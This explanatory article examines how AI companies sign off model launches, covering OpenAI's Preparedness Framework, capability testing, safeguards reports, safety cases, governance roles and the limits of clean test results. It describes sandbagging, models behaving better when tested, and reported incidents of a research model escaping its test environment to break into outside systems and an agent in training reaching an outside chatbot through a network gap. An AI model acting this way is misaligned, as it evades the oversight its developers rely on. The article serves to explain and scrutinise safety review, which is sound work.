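# Launch sign-offs at AI companies and what they show about a model's safety

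## What a launch sign-off is and what "all systems green" can mean

A launch sign-off is a recorded approval by a named person or body for a release to go ahead. Companies that build large AI models use sign-offs before they open a new model to customers. Staff test the model and the service around it, reviewers weigh the results, and someone with the authority approves the release or holds it back. The company then announces the launch, often in a post of one or two sentences, which is all most people see of the process.

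Launch sign-offs and much of their vocabulary are older than AI. NASA (2026), the US space agency, published a photograph of a sign-off from 12 March 2026. It shows Amit Kshatriya, the agency's associate administrator, signing the certification of flight readiness for Artemis II, a test flight around the Moon with four astronauts. The caption gives his name, the date and the review that preceded the signature.

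The go/no-go decision is the final choice to release a model or hold it back, and it can come after a sign-off. A rocket with a signed certificate can still stay on the pad if someone answers "no-go" minutes before liftoff. Launch readiness is broader than either and means that a company has checked everything the launch needs, including computing capacity, the product itself, legal questions, security and safety. A model with excellent safety results is not ready in this sense if the company lacks the chips to serve it.

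Launch sign-offs address severe risks mainly through a frontier safety framework, a company's published rules for testing its most capable models and deciding which protections they need. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its protections. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the company's model Astra at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

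A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use or restricting who gets access. For example, in November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. For GPT-6 Cyber, it would include the chance that a vetted customer misuses the model or loses control of an account.

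In the passages of its framework that METR reproduces, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the lower "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Somebody has to judge what counts as sufficient, because no test score settles it, and this is a large part of why sign-offs exist.

The public learns about these judgements mainly from the system card, or model card, which a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published one for GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, the day it released the model.

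### Go and no-go in spaceflight

NASA staff say "go" at several points before a launch, and it does not always mean the same thing. NASA's *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005), a directive revalidated in April 2025, sets out the order of reviews for missions that fly on commercial rockets. Thirty to sixty days before launch, managers certify that work on joining the rocket and spacecraft can proceed. Between twelve and three days before launch, they hold a flight readiness review at the launch site, where they close actions left over from earlier reviews. The launch readiness review takes place no later than the day before launch. At its end, the programme manager, the spacecraft's mission director, the launch manager, the rocket contractor, a range official and the independent safety and engineering authorities all sign the certificate of flight readiness.

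The launch manager conducts the final poll about five minutes before launch, asking each party whether its part of the mission is ready. Every party must answer "go" before the countdown can enter its last phase. Once that phase has begun, nobody may waive a mandatory launch constraint.

Participants in a flight readiness review for a crewed mission have a harder question to answer, because they must decide whether the engineering evidence justifies flying at all. Most of these reviews end in a unanimous "go". *Getting to "Yes"* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013), an article for a NASA magazine, describes one that did not. During a space shuttle flight in November 2008, a fragment broke off part of a valve that regulates hydrogen flow, and NASA had to decide whether the next mission, STS-119, could fly with valves of the same design. At the first review, on 3 February 2009, engineers said they could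 not estimate how likely another break was or what a loose fragment would do.

The second review, on 20 February, lasted nearly fourteen hours and was attended by well over a hundred people. New data arrived during the meeting, some of it bad. One engineer took a call from a test site and told the room that the particles in the impact tests had been softer than they should have been. Bill Gerstenmaier, who chaired the review, spoke about how a delay would hurt the programme, which a few participants took as pressure to approve. He then gave the groups forty minutes to confer before polling them. The engineering and safety organisations said they did not see adequate grounds to fly, and NASA delayed the launch. By the third review, on 6 March, engineers had found a way to screen the valve parts for cracks without ruining them. The board approved the flight, and the shuttle Discovery lifted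 off on 15 March.

The same two disciplines had also opposed the launch of STS-121 in June 2006, but that time NASA flew. In SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006), Gerstenmaier reported that the safety office and the chief engineer had both recommended against flying, though neither objected to the decision to go ahead. The worry was that foam would break off the shuttle's fuel tank. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme manager, had put the foam at the top of the risk chart because he thought the risk was too high for him to accept on his own authority. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, accepted it. He argued that this part of the foam had never caused the loss of a shuttle in 114 flights, and that a crew in a damaged shuttle could shelter on the space station until rescue came. In his view, the agency was risking the shuttle programme, not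 the astronauts. He told reporters that "Advisors advise", while the administrator has to decide.

Anyone reading the transcript can see who objected, what risk remained and who accepted it, even if they disagree with Griffin's reasoning. He conceded that NASA's models predicted a worse problem than the flight record showed, and that this was a warning sign. NASA later wrote a similar arrangement into its rules for astronaut flights on commercial spacecraft. Under the *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2021), board members state their recommendations in a poll, and the chair "shall consider" the results when making the final decision. A member who disagrees can support the decision anyway or raise a formal dissent, which goes up to more senior management. If the chair accepts the risk and proceeds, the dissent stays on the record. A "no" at the review is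 therefore advisory, unlike a "no" in the final poll described in the launch directive, which stops the countdown.

### Readiness in software

Software companies also run readiness reviews, but these ask a narrower question, and a "no" carries much less force. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, use a production readiness review. According to Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model*, one to three of these engineers go through a service with a checklist written for it. They check, for example, whether an update would affect too much of the system at once and whether failures that users can see trigger an alert. They want to know whether the service is in good enough shape for their team to take over running it.

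If the answer is "no", the team does not take over the service until the developers and reviewers have improved it enough. In the simplest version, the service has usually launched already, so a "no" cannot stop the launch. The practice has spread beyond Google. An article published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, lists the usual concerns of such a review as observability, reliability, incident handling, scalability, security and disaster recovery.

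Google also had a team of launch coordination engineers who acted as gatekeepers, "signing off on launches determined to be 'safe'", according to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*. The quotation marks around "safe" are Google's, and they are apt because the team audited products against standards of robustness, scalability and reliability. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, gives a fair idea of what the team reviewed: traffic estimates, load tests, machine and network failures, backups, a security design review, a code audit, spam risk and staged rollouts. Nearly all of it concerns whether the service will stay up and keep intruders out.

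This sense of "safe" doesn't fit AI models well. Reliability engineers consider a service unsafe when it breaks, but a model can be dangerous because it works as intended. CNA reported that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. Both defenders and attackers want that ability, and a load test would not measure it. An AI company still needs a reliability review, but passing it is no evidence about the risk of misuse.

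### What can be green at an AI launch

No AI company appears to use "all systems green" as a defined status, and the informal phrase has no agreed meaning. Colour words in general are a poor guide to what a company has checked. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in late 2025 in response to Google's release of a rival model, as Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune*. News agencies that wrote of a "green light" for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 meant that the US government had reportedly dropped its objections. Someone who calls an AI launch green could mean any of the following.

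| What may be "green" | The question behind it | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Does the company have enough chips for the expected users? | How the model behaves |
| Product quality | Is the model good, fast and cheap enough for customers? | Whether it is equally useful to attackers |
| Legal review | May the company lawfully release the model? | Risks that no law covers |
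| Security | Can outsiders steal the model or break into the service? | Harm by users with ordinary access |
| Safety review | Do the test results and safeguards meet the company's own rules? | Dangers outside those rules, and whether the rules are strict enough |
| Government clearance | Do officials still object to the release? | What the officials tested, and how thoroughly |

Altman's post on X about GPT-4.5, from 27 February 2025, shows how quickly the meaning of "ready" can shift from one row to another. He opened by announcing that the model was ready and praised it as the first that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person, which is a claim about product quality. He then said that the model was very large and expensive, and that OpenAI had run out of GPUs, the chips that run such models. OpenAI didn't yet have the capacity to serve everyone it had in mind, so subscribers to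 the cheaper Plus plan would have to wait until it added tens of thousands of GPUs the following week. Altman did not mention safety testing, so his post isn't evidence of whether OpenAI had done any. The system card came out the same day, which is a reason not to assume it had done none.

OpenAI's post of 7 July 2026 gave even less information. The company wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna, "will launch publicly this Thursday" and that it was widening preview access. *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026), an AFP report in Geo News, noted that the company gave no further details. Readers could not tell from the post whether the remaining obstacle had been computing capacity, an unfinished safeguard or the government review that had delayed the release.

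Elon Musk was more specific that week about his company's Grok 4.5. In a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Returns To The Ring As Anthropic's Cheaper AI Raises The Stakes*, he based the public release on "strong positive feedback from customers" in a beta test. Beta testers can judge well whether a model is useful, but most will never have tried to build a weapon, so their feedback is poor evidence of whether the model would help someone do it.

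Legal review and security seldom appear in launch posts, though both can hold up a release. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, so a company's lawyers must check whether a release follows the company's own published rules, and the answer can depend on the safety review. Security also overlaps with safety. Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared cover protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring or access limits.

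Even the statement that a model "passed safety review" is incomplete unless it specifies which review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off test environments, use by the company's own employees, and release to outsiders. The company requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, and it relies on different protections at each one. During research, it relies more on containment and monitoring because it is less certain how the model will behave. Approval for employee use is therefore a real safety sign-off, but it doesn't settle whether the model should be released to the public.

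GPT-6 Cyber shows the difference between a launch status and a safety finding, because OpenAI announced both on the same day. On 5 November 2026, the company released the model and rated it "Critical" in cybersecurity, up from "High" for its predecessor. Neither the release nor the rating can be inferred from the other. A company may release a model with alarming test results because it trusts its access restrictions, or delay a harmless one because it lacks chips. A launch status records only a decision, so a reader who wants to know what the evidence showed needs the safety finding.

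## Deciding what must be reviewed and collecting the evidence

Before anyone can make a safety finding, staff have to decide whether a release needs a review, test the model and write up the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's procedure for each step. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, may soon be replaced. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, though OpenAI still rated Astra against the framework's thresholds on 1 September.

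OpenAI's head of preparedness leads the technical work. When the company advertised the job in December 2025, the duties included working out how a model could cause severe harm, running the tests, setting the thresholds and determining when a release needs more safeguards, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

### Which releases need a review

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability under the framework: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. An ability qualifies for tracking only if staff can measure it and it could plausibly lead to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to undo, and it must be something people couldn't already cause with existing tools, such as those of 2021. OpenAI decided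 that persuasion did not meet these criteria and handles it through other policies, so a model could be very good at political manipulation and still pass this review.

OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated release that has "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold in one of the three tracked areas, if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the resulting risks.

| Release | When the framework covers it |
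|---|---|
| A frontier model for outside customers | Always |
| An agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools), even if only employees use it | If it substantially extends what such systems can do |
| An existing model with new features or new forms of access | If the change means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply |
| A small update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one | If its abilities increase unexpectedly and significantly |

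The third row is easy to overlook because the model itself doesn't change. If a company starts letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), a customer may be able to remove the refusals that the earlier review relied on. Publishing the weights has a similar effect.

One weakness of the scope rule is that staff must judge whether a threshold is within plausible reach before they have the full test results. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that reviews the evidence and recommends whether to deploy, settles ambiguous cases. For models derived from one that stayed below the "High" threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures unless it has reason to believe that abilities have increased significantly. A series of small, unsurprising updates could add up to a large change. A reviewer can guard against this by comparing each update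 with the last fully reviewed version, not just the last release.

Legal duties can bring in risks that the framework leaves out. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices meet requirements in California and the European Union. This document sets a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. But OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, so a clean pre-release review is weak evidence about manipulation.

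### Testing what the model can do

OpenAI's testers try to find out what a capable attacker could get from the model. According to the Preparedness Framework, they use the model's most powerful settings and the best available scaffolds, which are the software and tools that help a model carry out long tasks. They also use a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, which may require a separate variant, because otherwise a low score could mean only that the model declined to answer. If the company plans to release the weights, the testers should also fine-tune the model, because attackers will be able to do the same.

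Every covered model goes through scalable evaluations before release. These are automated tests that stand in for the dangerous ability, which staff usually can't measure directly. For biological weapons, specialists wrote tests on sensitive information, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work, at five stages from the first idea to the release of an agent. Each scalable evaluation has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. This makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

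The automated tests are quick enough to repeat for frequent releases, but they're only proxies. A model can answer questions about laboratory work correctly and still be of little use to a novice whose experiment keeps failing. Deep dives are slower investigations that check what the automated scores mean. They can include consultations, laboratory studies, tests by outside organisations, and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The SAG can ask for a deep dive when it needs more evidence.

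OpenAI notes in its governance framework that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has. For example, a model that fails basic questions about viruses probably can't guide someone through making one. A model that answers them all may still be unable to, so a deep dive is the natural next step.

When a model's automated test results stay below the indicative thresholds, the SAG may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability and recommend no further action, without an expert ever examining the model. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests, but a test that worked for last year's models can miss a new way of reaching the same result. Reviewers should ask when somebody last compared each automated test with expert findings, and on which model.

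### Lower bounds and "cannot rule out"

OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on capability, since testers have limited tools and time. Attackers may later get more out of the same model by finding better prompts or building a better scaffold. OpenAI has committed to including this uncertainty in its assessments and to reassessing its tests as techniques improve.

A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI uses the term sandbagging for when a model performs significantly differently in a test than under real conditions. If a model has the ability and tendency to sandbag, the framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes this or a conservative upper bound on what the model could do, which amounts to assuming that it is more capable than its scores indicate.

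Both problems explain why a company might apply safeguards without proof that a model is dangerous. "We cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold" means that the evidence is compatible with a dangerous ability, even if nobody has seen the model use it. OpenAI reports in the governance framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold in such cases, as a precaution. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*, reported that in December 2025 the company was taking this approach more broadly and planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk.

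The rule gives companies a sensible incentive to improve their tests. A company with poor tests will often be unable to rule out that its model has reached a threshold, so it has to add more safeguards until its tests improve. The burden falls partly on legitimate users, such as a biologist whose ordinary question the model refuses. However, OpenAI's sentence describes what the company has done in the past and isn't a promise to do the same every time.

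Under the rule, two models can also receive the same rating on very different evidence. One may have shown the ability in tests, while the company could not rule it out in the other. OpenAI first thought that Astra might reach the "Critical" level, and after more evaluations it concluded that Astra did. A reader of a system card should check whether the company is claiming that the model has the ability or only that it could not rule the ability out.

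### The two reports and the judgement of residual risk

Staff put the results of the scalable evaluations into a Capabilities Report for the SAG, along with any observations that affect how to read them, such as a broken test environment that could make a capable model look weak. The SAG then either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a deep dive. It considers all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a score above the indicative threshold doesn't automatically decide the outcome.

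If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also needs to know whether the protections are good enough. Staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which should contain:

- the ways in which severe harm could come about in this particular release, each matched to the safeguards and security controls against it
- details of how well those safeguards work
- an assessment of the residual risk
- any notable limitations of the information

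OpenAI starts with the ways a model could cause harm. For each one, staff identify a safeguard, choose how to measure its effectiveness, and set the level it must reach. They consider malicious users separately from misaligned models, which pursue harmful ends on their own.

To show that a model is protected against malicious users, a company can argue that the model won't give dangerous help, that monitors will catch misuse before it does unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. Each argument needs its own evidence. For refusals, OpenAI suggests measuring how much effort red-teamers need to get past them. For monitoring, it suggests measuring how much misuse the monitors detect and how quickly staff fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a trick that defeats the refusals). For access, red-teamers can test how many accounts they can open without being detected.

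For the risk of misalignment, the company might instead argue that the model can't complete harmful tasks alone, that it follows human values or instructions reliably, that overseers would notice harmful actions in time, or that the surrounding system gives it no means to act. One proposed test of the last argument is a "canary evaluation", in which the model faces a weaker version of the real security controls. If the model can't defeat them, the company has some reason to trust the real controls.

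Version 2 also dropped the practice of rerunning capability tests with the model's safeguards switched on, which OpenAI now calls flawed. A safeguarded model will score badly if it refuses the questions, but that shows little about whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker who spends a week looking for a way round the refusals.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no numerical limit on the risk that may remain after safeguards are applied. The company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) weighs the model's capability, the harm it could lead to and the measured strength of the safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose different conditions for release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

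The SAG also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. If a competitor releases a model at the "High" or "Critical" level without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, judge that lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous ability achieves less when people can get it elsewhere. Still, under this clause, a release that was unacceptable a month earlier could become acceptable without any improvement in the model or its safeguards.

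Under the governance framework, the company also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. This may be the most useful part of the file for a reviewer. If a justification depends on vetted customers or on a monitoring team of a certain size, a later change to either should reopen the review.

Other companies organise the same material differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its pair of reports parallels Anthropic's policy at the time. METR documented that this policy paired every capability threshold with "Required Safeguards" meant to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now relies on Risk Reports, which assess overall risk by considering a model's abilities, how they could cause harm and the protections in force together. This makes it easier to see how one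 weakness affects another. A Risk Report isn't tied to a single launch, so someone assessing a new release should check that the latest report covers that model, or that Anthropic has explained what the model changes.

Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. METR's comparison lists three sets, covering misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. When a model reaches a relevant level, Google DeepMind's framework calls for a safety case review before external launch, in which staff must show how they have reduced the risk to a manageable level. For advanced machine learning research, the company extends this review to large-scale internal use. Like OpenAI's Safeguards Report, the review connects particular dangers to particular protections. The three formats don't share a scale for residual risk,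 so a level of risk that is acceptable at one company may not be acceptable at another.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to both development and deployment. It says developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough for either, where "safe enough" means that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. A list of test scores doesn't meet this standard, because someone still has to explain how the scores support the conclusion.

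An assessment at OpenAI shows what such an argument might look like. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, will examine there:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

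The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model could plan sabotage without leaving signs in its reasoning, a clean record in tests and internal use would be much less reassuring. Setting out the claims this way shows a reviewer where the argument would fail, which is harder to see in a table of results.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation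 or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices, so there was not yet a finished standard to check a company against.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) had already recommended doing risk management before the final training run, partly because doing it then reduces the burden later. Starting early also matters for safety, because a model can do damage while it's still in training.

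By November, OpenAI was introducing a safety case process that requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI accepted that the process would slow its releases. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes a further proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to exceed a set capability limit.

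They prefer to base these limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity has a version of the lower-bound problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that it misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could stay under its limit and still become more capable. He also conceded that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

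### A safety review before each stage

A review just before public release comes too late for some risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that an AI agent could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company while employees were using it, or even during training. The Preparedness Framework partly addresses this by covering major internal agents and letting OpenAI test a checkpoint (a version of a model saved partway through training) if it expects severe risks during development.

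OpenAI's three-stage process of 18 November 2026 goes further, with one safety review before internal deployment (use by employees) and another before external deployment (release to outsiders). Both reviews cover the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese news report on the process. OpenAI tightened its requirements after a research model escaped from its test environment in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

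During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without an internet connection and inside several layers of isolation, and it uses groups of its strongest models to look for ways out. An incident on 20 September provided evidence of how well these safeguards worked. An agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. A reviewer who asked only whether the monitoring had worked would have missed this slow response. OpenAI has since built a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

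OpenAI regards moving a model to internal deployment as a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before the move, staff test the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. For example, a model that writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. Some tests look for specific failures, such as getting round security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' work with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. The company also installs the same classifiers it uses in its public products, automatic filters meant to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

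Internal use then produces evidence for the next review. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains how OpenAI learned the value of internal use in July. The company had let some employees use a model trained to work on tasks for long periods, and they saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. Even careful short tests can miss such failures, because a model that works on a problem for a long time has more opportunities to take an action nobody wanted than a short test gives it.

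Before external deployment, staff run a larger set of alignment and safety evaluations. They test the robustness of the most advanced models with automated attacks, and they review alerts from the internal stage for changes in behaviour. OpenAI uses outside testers for its most capable models and publishes a system card. Reviewers must now consider a much wider range of users and tasks, including people who want the model to cause harm.

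The first review has to rely on tests in artificial conditions, because more realistic evidence becomes available only after employees start using the model. OpenAI therefore monitors all internal use of frontier models outside the isolated environments, looking especially for attempts to copy data out or send confidential information to the wrong place.

### How much a clean test result can show

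All these reviews include results of the form "we tried this many times and nothing went wrong". Suppose a company wants to know how often its model gives dangerous help when a user tries to get past its refusals. Testers make 300 independent attempts, and the model refuses every time.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

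(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If a model's true failure rate were higher than 1%, a run of 300 trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. The rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the 300 trials are also compatible with a rate of 1%, which would produce about 10,000 failures in a million similar attempts.

For large numbers of clean trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

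| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | About 100 |
| 300,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 10 |

A single failure in the original 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Whether any of these rates is acceptable depends on the harm. Ten rude replies in a million would hardly matter, while ten successful requests for help with a biological weapon might be intolerable.

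Few companies could have experts carry out 300,000 careful attempts, which is one reason to use several layers of protection. If refusals let through about 1% of attempts and monitoring misses at most 1% of those, the two layers together would let through at most about 1 attempt in 10,000. But testers must measure the monitor on attempts that got past the refusals, because a disguised request may fool both layers for the same reason. The combined protection would then be much weaker than the multiplication suggests.

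The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers wrote only ten different requests and ran each 30 times, the 300 results may provide little more information than ten trials would. In the extreme case, where every repetition of a request gives the same outcome, the upper bound is about 26%.

Another assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Real attackers keep trying, share what works and repeat it, so a single jailbreak that the testers missed could succeed almost every time. Measuring red-teamers' success against the resources they spend, as OpenAI suggests, is therefore often more informative than measuring a failure rate. The result also applies only to the checkpoint and settings the testers used.

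The hardest problem arises when a model recognises that it's in a test. If it then behaves better than usual, even 300,000 clean trials only put a bound on how it behaves in tests, and more trials of the same kind don't help. OpenAI includes this possibility in its risk tiers for loss of control. The lowest tier describes models that can understand, if prompted, that someone is evaluating them, and that may subtly underperform when instructed to. Models in the next tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods.

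Replaying real work from Codex may make it harder for the model to recognise a test, and monitoring internal use avoids the artificial setting. But most employees don't want to misuse the model, so their experience is better evidence about misalignment than about what an attacker could do.

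## Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises on whether to release a model, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework describes these roles. Other companies divide the work differently, so "safety signed off" can mean that the safety reviewers could have stopped the release, or only that someone asked for their opinion.

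### The chain of decision at OpenAI

The process begins with the staff who test the model and write the reports for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI created the SAG and a Preparedness team in December 2023, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the Preparedness team was to do the technical work and send the SAG regular reports with the latest evidence and any changes it recommended.

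It is less clear who does this work now. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The SAG's formal powers are the same either way, but it can judge only the evidence it receives. Someone reviewing a launch should ask which team produced that evidence and who it reports to.

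The SAG's members are OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. "OpenAI Leadership", which in the framework means the CEO or a person the CEO designates, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair's role is supposed to rotate, but OpenAI sets no fixed term. Appendix B contains no voting rule, and the chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", so the group's recommendation may not reflect what most members think.

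On some questions the SAG has real authority. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm, and it settles whether a doubtful case falls under the framework. These powers matter more than they may seem to, because a danger that is missing from the threat model will probably be missing from the tests as well. On the launch itself, the SAG only recommends. Once it has reviewed the safeguards, it can reach one of three findings:

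- It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and it recommends deployment. Leadership can still hold the model back, for instance because the company lacks chips.
- It needs more evidence that the safeguards work, and it asks for further evaluation. OpenAI sets no limit on how long this can take, but leadership can end the wait by deciding without an answer.
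- It finds the safeguards insufficient. It then recommends better safeguards or different conditions of release, such as access for fewer customers, and leadership chooses whether to accept them.

OpenAI also expects the SAG to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. An unfavourable finding is therefore more likely to narrow a release than to cancel it.

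All three findings go to leadership, which makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk. Appendix B describes these decisions as "informed by" the SAG's recommendations, which is weaker than being bound by them. The CEO can delegate the decision, so an outsider needs the name on the record to know who accepted the risk.

Leadership can also decide without the SAG taking part. OpenAI says the group does not have the ability to "filibuster", meaning that it can't block a decision by delaying it. The rule sensibly keeps a committee that can't find a date to meet from stopping a launch by accident, but it isn't limited to slow committees or emergencies, so leadership could also skip the SAG on a routine decision. OpenAI has a separate fast track for urgent risks, in which the SAG processes a report quickly and its chair coordinates with leadership.

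The hardest case is when the SAG finds the safeguards insufficient and the CEO disagrees. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks, and makes the SAG responsible for assessing whether they do. But leadership makes the final decision, so the promise restricts the reasons a CEO can give for launching much more than it restricts whether the model launches. A CEO who conceded that the risk was too high and launched anyway would break the framework, but one who concluded that the SAG had been too cautious could launch and, on a natural reading of the text, stay within it.

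There should at least be a record of such a decision. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports the SAG receives and the group's decision and reasoning. The governance framework also requires OpenAI to draw on the SAG's recommendations when it justifies accepting the remaining risk. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendations, subject to limits for highly sensitive information.

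OpenAI promises the public less. For major deployments, it commits to publishing the scope of the tests, the results in each tracked area, its reasoning for the decision and any other context that was decisive. For a model above the "High" threshold, it adds information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarise all of this. The list does not include the SAG's recommendation or whether leadership followed it. OpenAI could therefore publish a system card that covers every item without telling readers that its own advisers had objected. NASA, by contrast, told reporters that Michael Griffin had approved the shuttle flight STS-121 against the advice of his safety office and chief engineer.

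### What the board can do

Appendix B gives the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "visibility into processes". The committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". The appendix does not require the committee's approval for a launch, or even that the committee be told in advance.

Other documents give the committee more power than Appendix B does. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns. In October 2025, when OpenAI needed Delaware's attorney general not to object to its restructuring, she issued a statement saying that the committee can require protective measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. However, the power to halt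 a release doesn't oblige the committee to examine every one, so it may not have studied a launch that it didn't stop.

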